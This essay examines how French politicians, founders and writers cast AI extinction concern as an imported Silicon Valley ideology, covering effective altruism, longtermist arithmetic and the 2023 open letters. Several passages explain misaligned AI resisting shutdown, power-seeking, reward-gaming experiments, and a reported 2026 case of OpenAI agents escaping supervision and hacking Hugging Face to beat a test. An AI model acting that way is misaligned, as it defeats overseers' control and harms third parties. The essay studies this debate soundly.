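# The French reading of AI extinction risk as a Silicon Valley ideology

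## What extinction concern claims, and what its French critics say about it

Extinction concern is the view that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity and that policy should address this now. Computer scientists in several countries and some leaders of the largest AI companies hold this view. Since 2023, many French politicians, officials, company founders and writers have responded by describing the people who hold it. They say the fear is an American idea that belongs to a Silicon Valley movement or serves Silicon Valley firms. This response combines several charges. One has nothing to do with America, and most could be true even if the danger is real.

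### The concern in its own terms

The argument starts from the leading AI companies' goal of building a system that can do almost any intellectual task better than people can. Engineers train such a system and reward the behaviour they want, rather than writing its aims line by line. They then infer from its behaviour what it has learned to pursue. A system can pass every test and still have learned a goal different from the one its makers intended. Researchers call such a system misaligned.

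The essayist Brennan writes in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that when a normal program malfunctions, people switch it off until they find the bug, whereas a misaligned AI will try to stop them, and may do so by driving them extinct. Almost any goal is harder to achieve once a system is turned off, so a sufficiently capable system has a reason to resist. The argument does not assume that the AI hates anyone. The result is called loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. Existential risk is a slightly wider notion than extinction risk, since it also covers any other irreversible loss of humanity's prospects, such as a permanent dictatorship.

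People dispute every step of the argument. One can expect very capable machines but doubt that they will have goals in any useful sense, or accept that they will have goals but think that engineers will catch the bad ones in time. In September 2026, French media took up an estimate of a ten per cent risk of extinction from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic. The Catholic philosopher Durano (2026) opened her column *IApocalypse* with it. By her account, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, backed the estimate on the BBC the next day, and 17 per cent of AI researchers had already given the same figure in a 2022 survey. These estimates are judgements that nobody can check against a record of past extinctions.

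### The vocabulary of the dispute

Effective altruism is a movement that began in Oxford around 2009 to 2011 and uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. The philosopher Crary (2021), in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, a hostile account, describes it as a programme for rationalising charitable giving. It first asked which charity helps the most people per pound or per hour. Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who champions the movement, said in an Associated Press interview that it began with extreme poverty, and that AI safety is one element of it but in his view not the majority one (*Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement*, La Nación, December 2026). The movement nonetheless has ties to AI companies. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, describes Anthropic's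 chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a key figure of the movement's early days who now keeps his distance from it. In France, Puel (2026), in *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?*, presents an interview on the question of how a method for judging anti-poverty policies ended up serving the giants of AI.

Longtermism, which grew out of effective altruism, is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. It rests on a multiplication. If the future could hold a trillion people, and each counts as much as anyone alive today, then lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 10¹² × 10⁻⁶, or a million, lives in expectation. If only the eight billion people now alive are counted, the same reduction saves 8,000. The far future therefore matters enormously to the calculation when the probability at stake is tiny, but much less for someone who believes Coxon's ten per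 cent, because a tenth of eight billion is already 800 million.

TESCREAL is a label that the philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined for a group of beliefs that they find behind the race to build advanced AI. The letters stand for:

- transhumanism, the wish to enhance human bodies and minds by technology;
- extropianism and cosmism, two near-synonyms for the hope of settling space and creating "posthuman" minds;
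- singularitarianism, the expectation of superhuman intelligence fairly soon;
- rationalism, a community that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve how people reason;
- effective altruism and longtermism.

Brennan points out that Torres and Gebru apply the label broadly enough to cover both Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delaying AI leads to deaths.

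Two terms come from politics. Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them, so that the rules serve them rather than the public. A simple example would be a required safety test that large firms can afford but start-ups cannot. Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to run, inspect and govern the digital systems it depends on without the consent of foreign firms or governments. French governments cared about digital sovereignty well before people in Paris were discussing extinction risk from AI.

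### The two texts of 2023

Most people outside the field met the concern through two short documents. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the first, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023. The Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The Institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

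The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter. The letter asks whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization", alongside questions about propaganda and the automation of jobs. It adds that such decisions should not fall to "unelected tech leaders", an objection that many French critics of Silicon Valley could also have raised.

According to Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting the heads of several non-profits and two of the best-known academics in AI, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Both men signed, and Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, did too. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) counted more than 1,100 names within days,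 including several philosophers, and the total is now 31,810. The Institute admitted that some early names were false, because the letter had leaked before it could verify them.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the second text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single 22-word sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories did not ask for a pause, a law or an agency. The Center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice their worry and to show them how many others shared it.

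This time the heads of the leading laboratories signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei. Altman had not signed the March letter, and Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that he had criticised it for lacking technical nuance, though the new statement, at one sentence, had little room for nuance either. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also names as signatories Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, and professors from Chinese universities, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. Joseph Sifakis, a Turing Award winner in Grenoble at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, signed too. Yann LeCun, the French computer scientist who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, is not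 on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories.

The difference between the two texts matters to all the French criticism that followed. The heads of the laboratories signed the statement, which required nothing of them, but not the letter, which would have meant losing six months of work. A suspicious reader will see public relations in that choice, but that explanation does not apply to Sifakis or Hinton, who had no AI company to promote when they signed.

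### Five charges that French critics run together

Each sentence in the right-hand column is invented. The imaginary speaker makes one charge and rejects or ignores the other four.

| Charge | What the critic asserts | Invented sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | The concern belongs to a worldview, close to a faith, with its own picture of the future | "They are waiting for the Last Judgement, in Paris as much as in California, and they are quite sincere; some of their experiments are even rather good." |
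| Foreign origin | The concern came to France from American or British circles and has no independent base there | "It is a serious, honest, well-argued worry, and we imported every word of it." |
| Hype or diversion | Talk of extinction makes products look powerful, or draws attention away from present harms | "That Paris start-up talks about superintelligence to please investors and believes none of it, while the scientists next door have good reason to be afraid." |
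| Regulatory capture | Large firms use the concern to obtain rules that suit them | "The danger is real, French scientists saw it early, and our biggest firms will still use it to get a licence that no newcomer can afford." |
| Lack of evidence | Nobody has shown that AI could do this | "I don't mind who is worried, where they live or who pays them; I have yet to see a result that points to extinction." |

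Hype and diversion share a row because French critics nearly always combine them. Hype requires someone who gains from exaggeration, but ministers and newspapers have limited attention, so diversion can happen even when nobody gains.

These charges require different kinds of proof. One would establish foreign origin by tracing who in France took up the idea and from whom, and capture by looking at what firms asked legislators for and what they got. Only the charge that evidence is lacking bears directly on whether the machines are dangerous. It is not a claim about America, and many French statements make only this charge. In September 2026, the news site Atlantico asked a panel of essayists and academics what the ten per cent figure was really worth (*10% de chances d’être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète*, 2026). A guest could answer "very little" without mentioning Silicon Valley,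 and it would be a mistake to classify that answer as anti-American.

French critics usually make several of these charges at once. Benoit (2026), in *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?*, for the left-wing site Blast, writes that a deliberately vague "existential risk" attracts investors (hype), lets the AI giants write the rules (capture) and makes people forget the energy consumed and the jobs under threat (diversion). *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), in the trade-union magazine NVO, leads with lack of evidence, saying that research has tirelessly refuted the belief in extinction risk, and adds that the belief helps the firms steer public debate and regulation. Piquard (2023) made an early form of the ideology charge in Le Monde, in *Derrière l'intelligence artificielle, le retour d'utopies technologiques*, which links the messianic tone of Altman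 and Musk to transhumanism and longtermism.

Durano separates the two charges in practice, making the ideology charge but not the evidence charge. She writes of "techno-messianism" in Silicon Valley, yet she also recounts as fact that OpenAI's agents escaped supervision and hacked another company in the summer of 2026, and she counts this among the catastrophe scenarios already under way. David Sacks, an American adviser to President Trump, makes the ideology charge too, speaking of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Khaleej Times reported.

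### The French elite in this debate

These charges come from people whose office, company, laboratory or writing gives them a public platform. Some are ministers and envoys, such as Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the Paris AI summit, who had earlier co-chaired the government's AI commission. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, reports that this commission called existential risks hypothetical and suggested that others were using them to justify barriers to entry. Cédric O, a former digital minister, was writing about the pause letter by July 2023. Others are members of parliament, founders and scientists, including LeCun and the people behind Mistral, the best-known French AI start-up. Essayists, think tanks and journals of ideas also make these charges. Pajot (2024), at the French Institute of International Relations,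 lists diverting regulators' attention towards long-term risks as one of the strategies at work in the AI debate.

The French critics do not agree with one another. Sifakis signed the statement, but LeCun did not. The journal Le Grand Continent ran the sceptical interview on effective altruism, but some months earlier it had published the views of Roman Yampolskiy, one of the most alarmed AI safety researchers. In *L’IA est-elle en train de nous remplacer ?* (Storchan, 2026), he said that people are creating something able to replace or even destroy them.

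### Main dates, 2023 to autumn 2026

- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes its letter asking for a six-month pause.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes its one-sentence statement on extinction.
- 13 September 2023: Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, takes up the extinction warning before the European Parliament, which a mailing-list post, *La Presidente von der Leyen e il "rischio di estinzione da IA*", calls textbook regulatory capture.
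- November 2023: 28 countries, France among them, sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a British summit.
- March 2024: France's AI commission delivers its report to the government.
- February 2025: France hosts the next major AI summit in Paris.
- Autumn 2025: the Future of Life Institute calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public consents.
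- 9 September 2026: Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic, and the ten per cent figure reaches the French press.

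## The charge that extinction concern is an ideology

French critics who call extinction concern an ideology usually mean that it resembles a religion. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, made the comparison in April 2024, when he told the New York Times that a "very religious" fascination lay behind the talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) among big names in technology (Hogg, 2024, *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*). AGI is a system that does tasks as well as people or better. "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," Mensch said, adding that he did not believe in AGI because he was a strong atheist.

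It is a good line but a weak argument. Mensch was denying that the machine will ever exist. If he is right, there is no reason to fear extinction from it, but his atheism doesn't show that he is right. Whether engineers can build such a system has nothing to do with God, just as with a fusion reactor. Atheism also doesn't set him apart from the people he was mocking. Émile Torres, one of the two inventors of the TESCREAL label, blames the outlook on "a bunch of 20th-century atheists" who missed the comforts of religion, in a passage that Brennan quotes and disputes. Hogg adds that Mensch was asking for light regulation in Europe at the time, which might partly explain why he was so ready to dismiss the darker predictions.

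Durano, who is a believer, makes the same comparison in the Catholic outlet Aleteia on 22 September 2026, but complains that the religion is a false one. She says the "tech bros" of Silicon Valley share a single ideology that swings between "techno-messianisme" and survivalism for the rich. In her account, they believe that an apocalypse is coming and that a transhumanist golden age will follow, at least for some people. She borrows the philosopher Denis Moreau's idea that transhumanism is the latest form of millenarianism, a Christian heresy whose followers announce that the world will soon end and that they will survive. As evidence, she notes that Peter Thiel keeps invoking the Antichrist, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman put money into luxury bunkers, and Elon Musk has at least fourteen children.

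Durano has a second complaint, which I think most readers will find harder to shrug off.

Durano writes that setting "AI" against "humanity", like two armies, turns a product into an autonomous being and excuses the people who build it. She asks why they don't unplug the machine if they fear it so much. That is a fair question to put to Altman. It has less force against Geoffrey Hinton, who no longer works for Google, or against the people who signed the pause letter of March 2023, who were asking for something close to unplugging. Durano also holds that human extinction has already begun, because people have stopped having children and robots will take the children's place. But the technical argument could be right or wrong whatever happens to the birth rate.

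The religious comparison predates ChatGPT in France. In *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017), the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia attacked the Singularity, the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence and start improving themselves. His first objections are technical. Forecasts of the date rely on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Nothing guarantees that the trend will continue, and faster chips do not by themselves produce a machine with its own aims. He then compares the Singularity to Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements that saw the material world as a botched creation from which the spirit must escape. He also accuses the large technology firms of behaving like firemen who light fires. The technical argument does not depend on whether anyone in California is religious, but it predates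 large language models, so a reader in 2026 would want an updated version.

In *Les prophètes de l'IA* (2024), whose subtitle is about why Silicon Valley is selling us the apocalypse, the journalist Thibault Prévost treats the promise of salvation and the threat of doom as parts of one message. That message brings money and influence to the people who spread it, while the labour and energy behind their machines stay out of sight. The philosopher Éric Sadin makes a different criticism in *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* (2018), one that does not depend on AI killing anyone. He objects to AI that works exactly as its makers intend, because systems that tell people what is true and what to do wear away human judgement.

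Sadin called this outlook antihumanism, and the word has since spread more widely. On 20 February 2026, Altman defended the energy use of AI by remarking that a human also needs twenty years of life and food to become intelligent. L'ADN's *Intelligence artificielle* then asked whether Silicon Valley was turning against humans, and listed transhumanism, accelerationism and effective altruism as schools of thought under the TESCREAL label. Accelerationism has no letter in the acronym, and accelerationists want AI development to speed up, not pause. The commentators whom L'ADN cites are nearly all English-speaking, including The Atlantic, Torres and Gebru. Part of the French case against an imported ideology is therefore also imported. That does not make the case wrong, but it is a problem for French critics who object to the ideology because it is foreign.

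*L'opium des puissants* (Orlowski, 2026), published in the magazine Causeur on 15 August, ridicules the arithmetic of effective altruism. It calls the movement a "néo-morale Excel", a new morality done in a spreadsheet, with which technology gurus are winning over even heads of state. Andrew Orlowski is a British journalist, so this criticism is also an import. His example is sacrificing a child to save a Picasso, because selling the painting would pay for enough mosquito nets to save many children. Brennan's answer to such examples is that academic ethics is full of repugnant puzzles, such as whether to rescue one child or ten embryos from a fire, and that philosophers invent them to find where our principles fail.

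Antonin Broi has studied effective altruism more patiently. He is an ethicist with a doctorate from Sorbonne University who now studies the place of effectiveness in philanthropic decisions, according to the University of Geneva's *Antonin Broi* profile. Broi (2019), in *Effective altruism and systemic change*, suggested that critics should worry less about the movement's core principles and more about its working methods, especially two assumptions: that each extra euro spent on a cause does less good than the one before, and that cheap, easy gains remain available. Broi (2026), in *Effective Altruism*, an article in the French foresight review Futuribles (2026), finds that the movement can now, in some areas, "direct financial flows, structure priorities and influence research agendas". The abstract also calls the movement "extremely heterogeneous", which fits poorly with the charge that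 it is a creed.

His interview in Le Grand Continent, which Puel presented on 27 November 2026, frames the movement's path from anti-poverty work to AI more accusingly. In their introduction, the editors recall that Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, hid his fraud behind effective altruism, but they also urge readers to look past that image to the movement's economic, mathematical and philosophical origins. This is good advice, because the real dispute over longtermism is about the mathematics.

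### How longtermism gets to AI

William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, told Mounk in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism* that people confuse the aim of doing the most good with more controversial ideas such as utilitarianism. He said the real disagreements are about what follows from that aim.

Longtermists count future people equally with the living. MacAskill has estimated that eighty trillion people could still be born, or ten thousand for every person alive today. Most disasters leave survivors who can rebuild, but extinction would also prevent all future lives, so to longtermists, avoiding it seems more important than almost anything else.

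This reasoning leads to a focus on AI only when combined with a forecast that AI is the danger most likely to end the species. Brennan uses climate change to show how much depends on the forecast. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one in a thousand chance that climate change will cause extinction. Brennan thinks a longtermist who knew of no greater danger should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for one because they believe other threats are larger. On this reading, they disagree with Torres mostly about facts.

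Expected value is the tool for comparing such options. *A dangerous calculation*, a critical article in New Humanist, explains it using poker, where it is the money in the pot multiplied by the chance of winning it. Effective altruists first applied the method to charities that hand out mosquito nets, where one can at least count the deaths. Even there it can miss harms, since some people in Zambia used the nets for fishing and put food supplies at risk.

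Now apply it to extinction. All the numbers here are illustrative. A government can pay for only one of two programmes. Programme A is certain to save a million people who are alive today. Programme B lowers the probability of human extinction by one in ten million and has no other effect. With eighty trillion future people, B is worth

8 × 10¹³ × 10⁻⁷ = 8 × 10⁶,

or eight million lives in expectation, eight times as many as A. A government that maximises expected lives must choose B and let the million die, although B will almost certainly turn out to have made no difference.

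The result depends heavily on what goes in. Programme A saves 1,000,000 people in every row below.

| Assumption about programme B | Expected lives saved by B |
|---|---|
| 80 trillion future people, risk falls by 1 in 10 million | 8,000,000 |
| Same fall in risk, but only the 8 billion people now alive count | 800 |
| 80 trillion future people, but the risk really falls by 1 in 10 billion | 8,000 |
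| 80 trillion future people, but B is as likely to raise the risk by 1 in 10 million as to lower it | 0 |

The French critics rarely say which step they reject. Müller and Spielkamp, of the German organisation AlgorithmWatch, are more specific. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they object above all to what they call the false precision of the probabilities. Anyone can check how often a coin lands heads by tossing it, but estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe come from asking experts for their opinions. Nobody can tell by introspection whether a programme lowers the risk by one in ten million or one in ten billion, yet that difference decides which programme comes out ahead in the table.

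They also reject adding up benefits in this way. On a rights-based view, a government may not violate someone's basic rights for the sake of benefits elsewhere, however large. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) similarly criticises a "narrow view of human reason" that effective altruists derive from decision theory and economics. Yet Müller and Spielkamp accept that future individuals matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world. They think human rights violations could lead to democratic decay, then to a failure of international coordination, and finally to the end of civilisation. They consider this about as plausible as a misaligned AI ending civilisation, and think longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model.

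Some philosophers reject the argument at an earlier step. They hold that a person who never exists loses nothing, so creating more happy people does not make the world better. On this view, the second row of the table applies, where B saves 800.

The last row concerns the direction of the effect. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a leader from The Economist published in Hindustan Times, recalls that effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic because they believed that people who understood the technology's dangers should control it. By adding laboratories, and so competition, they have probably sped up its development. If so, some of the money given to reduce the risk may have increased it, and multiplying by eighty trillion makes that mistake larger too.

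Longtermists know that the calculation gives implausible results when probabilities become tiny. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet in return for an infinitesimal chance of saving an astronomical number of people, and can always raise the number. Brennan notes that philosophers in the movement generally treat this as a paradox to be solved and do not act on it. That is reassuring about their conduct, but the theory still has a problem, as Brennan admits, because its followers have to stop applying it at some point and have no clear rule for where to stop.

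### From "ideology" to "ignore it"

None of the French authors above sets out in numbered steps how one gets from the word "ideology" to the conclusion that governments can stop worrying. The argument that many of their readers will take away goes roughly like this:

1. Extinction concern rests on longtermism.
2. Longtermism is false or dangerous.
3. So governments may set extinction concern aside.

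The first premise is wrong because concern about extinction does not require longtermism. Suppose a French minister cares only about people now living in France and has no opinion about the distant future. She puts the chance of extinction from AI in the next ten years at one in a thousand, a hundredth of Jacob Coxon's estimate. France has about 68 million inhabitants, so the expected toll there is 68,000 deaths, roughly twice the number killed on French roads in a decade. She may reply that one in a thousand is absurdly high, and perhaps it is, but that objection is about the evidence and does not involve longtermism.

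Müller and Spielkamp blur this point when they illustrate the longtermist calculation with "even a 1% chance" of a consequence for virtually infinite generations. A 1% chance would justify concern even if only the people now alive counted. Hardly anyone has reorganised their life around a one-in-a-billion chance, and Brennan observes that the people who worry about AI generally expect it to arrive soon and do not think the danger remote.

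One can also look for longtermism in the argument itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a leading version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who claims that by 2070:

- it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals;
- there will be strong incentives to build them;
- building aligned systems will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use;
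- some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways;
- this will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity;
- that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

The first five premises are predictions about engineers, companies and machines. Only the last contains a moral judgement, and one can accept it out of concern for people already alive. Mensch's remark on AGI and Ganascia's doubts about Moore's law bear on the first premise. None of the premises is affected by Durano's reference to millenarians or Orlowski's to a spreadsheet.

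The first premise still has some merit as history. Many effective altruists came to AI through longtermism, and without them fewer people would have worked on the problem, though how far that holds in France is a separate question. This history explains how the subject gained researchers, not what their conclusions depend on.

The second premise combines two claims that need different evidence. A theory can be true and still dangerous in the wrong hands. Torres makes the case for danger by asking what could possibly be off the table if the end is paradise. Brennan replies that Torres has found little sign of longtermists acting on their wilder thought experiments. The large funders in the movement split their money between people alive today and people in the future, and its members universally condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud. I would add, against Brennan,

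 that universal condemnation after the event shows little about whether the ideas made the fraud easier beforehand. But a reader can leave the second premise undecided. If the concern does not need longtermism, refuting longtermism doesn't refute it.

### What the origin of a belief can show

Even if the first two premises were true, and everyone who fears extinction had got that fear from an ideology, the conclusion would not follow. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to treat a belief as false because of where it came from. Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. In 1965 radio astronomers detected the faint radiation that a hot early universe should have left behind, and after that it hardly mattered that Lemaître was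 a priest.

A stronger criticism concerns expert testimony. Ministers and newspaper readers mostly cannot judge the technical case, so they rely on experts. But an expert's warning is evidence of danger only if the expert would have been less likely to give it had there been no danger.

The point has a simple mathematical form. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that a listener starts with a 2 per cent belief that the danger is serious. An ordinary expert would sound the alarm with probability 0.8 if it is serious and 0.1 if it is not. After the warning, by Bayes' rule, the listener should believe in the danger with probability

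(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.14,

or about 14 per cent. A committed believer would sound the alarm with probability 0.9 in either case. The two 0.9s cancel, and the listener stays at 2 per cent. A hundred such believers who all learned the idea from one another would not move the listener either.

This is a serious argument, and Durano's comparison with millenarianism lends it some support. People have announced the imminent end of the world many times without good evidence, so when another group does it, their belief may have causes other than evidence. A researcher who joined the movement at nineteen, and whose friends, salary and sense of purpose all depend on the danger, could find it very hard to conclude at thirty that there is none. Outsiders are right to discount what such a person says.

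They should go back to what they would have believed without it, which in the example is 2 per cent, not zero. Even a completely successful debunking gives no reason to think the danger less likely than it seemed before anyone spoke. The same test applies to people who dismiss the danger. If Mensch disbelieves in AGI because he is an atheist, or because his company would prefer light regulation, his disbelief is no better evidence than the preacher's sermon.

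Whether the people who warn of extinction would do so regardless of the evidence is partly a factual question, and Brennan's objection that TESCREAL groups together opponents such as Yudkowsky and Andreessen helps to answer it. Brennan grants that the two share important assumptions: human minds are not unique, the future will get very strange very quickly, and intelligences descended from humanity should spread among the stars. A medieval peasant would similarly notice that Republicans and Democrats agree about voting and free speech, despite their quarrels. So the label can help an outsider follow the conversation. But if the same background produces both Yudkowsky and Andreessen, it cannot by itself explain why Yudkowsky is afraid. Some effective altruists also accept the case for worrying about AI without accepting transhumanism.

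A critic can answer that the shared assumptions might all be wrong, and that both men would then be wrong about how much AI matters. That is possible, but to show it the critic would have to argue against the assumptions, not just call them a bundle.

The Economist's leader, which accuses American critics of effective altruism of playing "the nerd" rather than the ball, credits effective altruists with repeated success in predicting AI's rapid progress. It adds that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios they blogged about years ago. Believers who ignored evidence would have been unlikely to do so well. Still, it is easier to forecast that AI will improve quickly than that it will kill everyone, and anyone who publishes enough frightening scenarios will see some of them partly come true.

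Experiments avoid the problem of testimony because people can repeat them without trusting whoever ran them first. Thorstad, a sceptic, collects several. Engineers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of tomatoes that visibly needed water, and it learned to put a bucket over its head, which hid the dry ones. They wanted another agent to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the red block's height, but it stood the red block on end and let it fall over. A third agent learned to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected keys and ignored the chests. Each system found an unintended way to score well or pursued an unintended goal.

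Thorstad accepts all of this but denies that it leads to extinction. The usual argument is that agents with many different goals will seek power because it helps with almost any goal. He replies that power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it, let alone pursuing it to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI would have to be drastically indifferent to human beings to accept their ruin for the sake of its goals, and the example of the bucket over the head is not evidence of such indifference. He finds that the mathematical theorems about power-seeking do not show that agents would pursue power in this way either.

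Thorstad also argues that errors of this kind become rarer and milder as systems learn from more of human knowledge. He asked GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is the weakest part of his case, since a system can describe good conduct and then behave differently when it has a task to complete. The OpenAI agents that hacked another company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026 (nearly 700 of them, by Durano's account) were far more capable than the tomato-watering system, and they had certainly read that hacking is wrong. The incident therefore counts against Thorstad's claim that learning more makes systems safer. But the agents were trying to beat a test,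 and Hugging Face stopped them, so it is not evidence of the drive for total power that he says nobody has shown.

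## Whether the concern is foreign to France

On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen opened her remarks to the European Parliament on the AI Act by repeating the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, published that May. The Commission also posted the sentence on Twitter, adding that Europe would lead the way with a global framework for guardrails, governance and guiding innovation. Later that month, in L'ADN's *L’IA serait un « risque existentiel » pour l’humanité*, the journalist Marine Protais wrote that disciples of an ideology devoted to saving future lives had carried an alarming message from Silicon Valley into European politics. She found it surprising that the Commission repeated the message without any context.

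Her article is the clearest French statement of the claim that the concern came from abroad, because she describes how the idea spread. She says existential risk is a longtermist term. Longtermism has influenced Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and these men fund the organisations that spread it. Two of these organisations published the open letters of 2023, and by September the president of the Commission was repeating one of them.

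Much of Protais's account holds up. A sentence published in San Francisco did reach Strasbourg almost unchanged in under four months. She is wrong that the pause letter also argued from extinction, since the word doesn't appear in its body. More importantly, the route she describes never reaches France. Her examples are the Commission and the British government, whose Frontier AI Taskforce had hired staff directly from longtermist and effective altruist organisations, according to the Politico investigation she cites. The only French expert she names, the computational scientist Aurélie Jean, appears as a sceptic.

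The speech is also weaker evidence of influence than it looks. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so von der Leyen was using a borrowed sentence to recommend an existing European proposal. To show that the sentence changed European policy, a critic would have to identify a provision that resulted from it.

### An idea older than the AI companies

L'ADN traces longtermism to Oxford, and Protais names William MacAskill as its main exponent. The distinction between Oxford and Silicon Valley matters if the charge is that Silicon Valley invented the fear, though a French reader may regard both places as "Anglo-Saxon".

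The worry about machines is older than longtermism. Alan Turing said in Manchester in 1951 that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, wrote that a machine clever enough to design better machines would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk in a 2002 paper, about fifteen years before the word "longtermism" came into use. So Protais reverses the order of the two terms, although the same circle of philosophers promoted both.

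All these texts are in English, as are the two public documents of 2023. A critic would be right to call the argument British and American in origin, but calling it Californian mostly describes who made it famous.

France has its own tradition of thinking about technology that escapes its makers' control. In *La Technique ou l'Enjeu du siècle* (1954), the sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that technique had become autonomous, growing by its own logic while people adapted to it. The title of Éric Sadin's 2018 book echoes Ellul's. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argued that people fail to prevent disasters because they don't believe in them, even when they know the facts. He proposed treating the catastrophe as our fixed future so that we find the will to avoid it.

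Neither of them predicted misaligned AI. Technique, as Ellul describes it, has no goals of its own and would not resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Calling Ellul a French founder of AI safety would be a stretch, but his work makes it hard to maintain that the idea of losing control of technology is foreign to French thought.

### Money from abroad

The funding behind the two 2023 documents supports part of the route Protais describes. The Future of Life Institute names Buterin as its largest donor by far and says he has no role in its decisions. Another donor, Jaan Tallinn, has sat on its board since its founding. Buterin is a Canadian born in Russia, and Tallinn is an Estonian engineer who helped build Skype. Much of this American institute's money therefore comes from people who are not American. The Institute also refuses donations from Big Tech and from companies trying to build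 AGI. As worded, that policy applies to companies but not to their founders. Musk gave the Institute ten million dollars in 2015, long before he founded his own AI company.

The link is more direct for the sentence that von der Leyen repeated. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* (2023) records a recommended grant of $1,866,559 to the Center, on top of support given that April, the month before the Center published the sentence. Open Philanthropy was then the largest funder in effective altruism, and most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, so a Silicon Valley fortune helped to fund the Center. But the October grant was an "exit grant", meant to cover about a year of operations while Open Philanthropy withdrew, and one would not expect a funder to withdraw from an organisation it relied on to spread its views.

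There is less evidence of foreign funding in France. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit set up in May 2024 by the French association EffiSciences, appealed for money on Manifund, an American website where donors fund charitable projects. The appeal is some evidence that CeSIA depended on foreign money, but it does not show how much of its budget came from abroad.

Pause IA is the French branch of PauseAI, a movement that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. The international body is a Dutch charitable foundation, registered in February 2024 with an address in Zeist. It says it uses some donations to fund local and national chapters, so money given in one country can pay for protests in another. The American branch is a separate entity with its own leaders and approach. Hardly anyone in France calls opposition to nuclear power a Dutch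 idea, even though Greenpeace also has its international headquarters in the Netherlands.

### The staff of the AI Office

A critic looking for effective altruists with some power over European rules can now point to particular officials. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that many officials in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office have links to effective altruism. The AI Office oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. He describes effective altruists competing with an older tradition of AI ethics, concerned with human rights, over which risks to put first, and finds the effective altruists' "catastrophist risk agenda" gaining ground.

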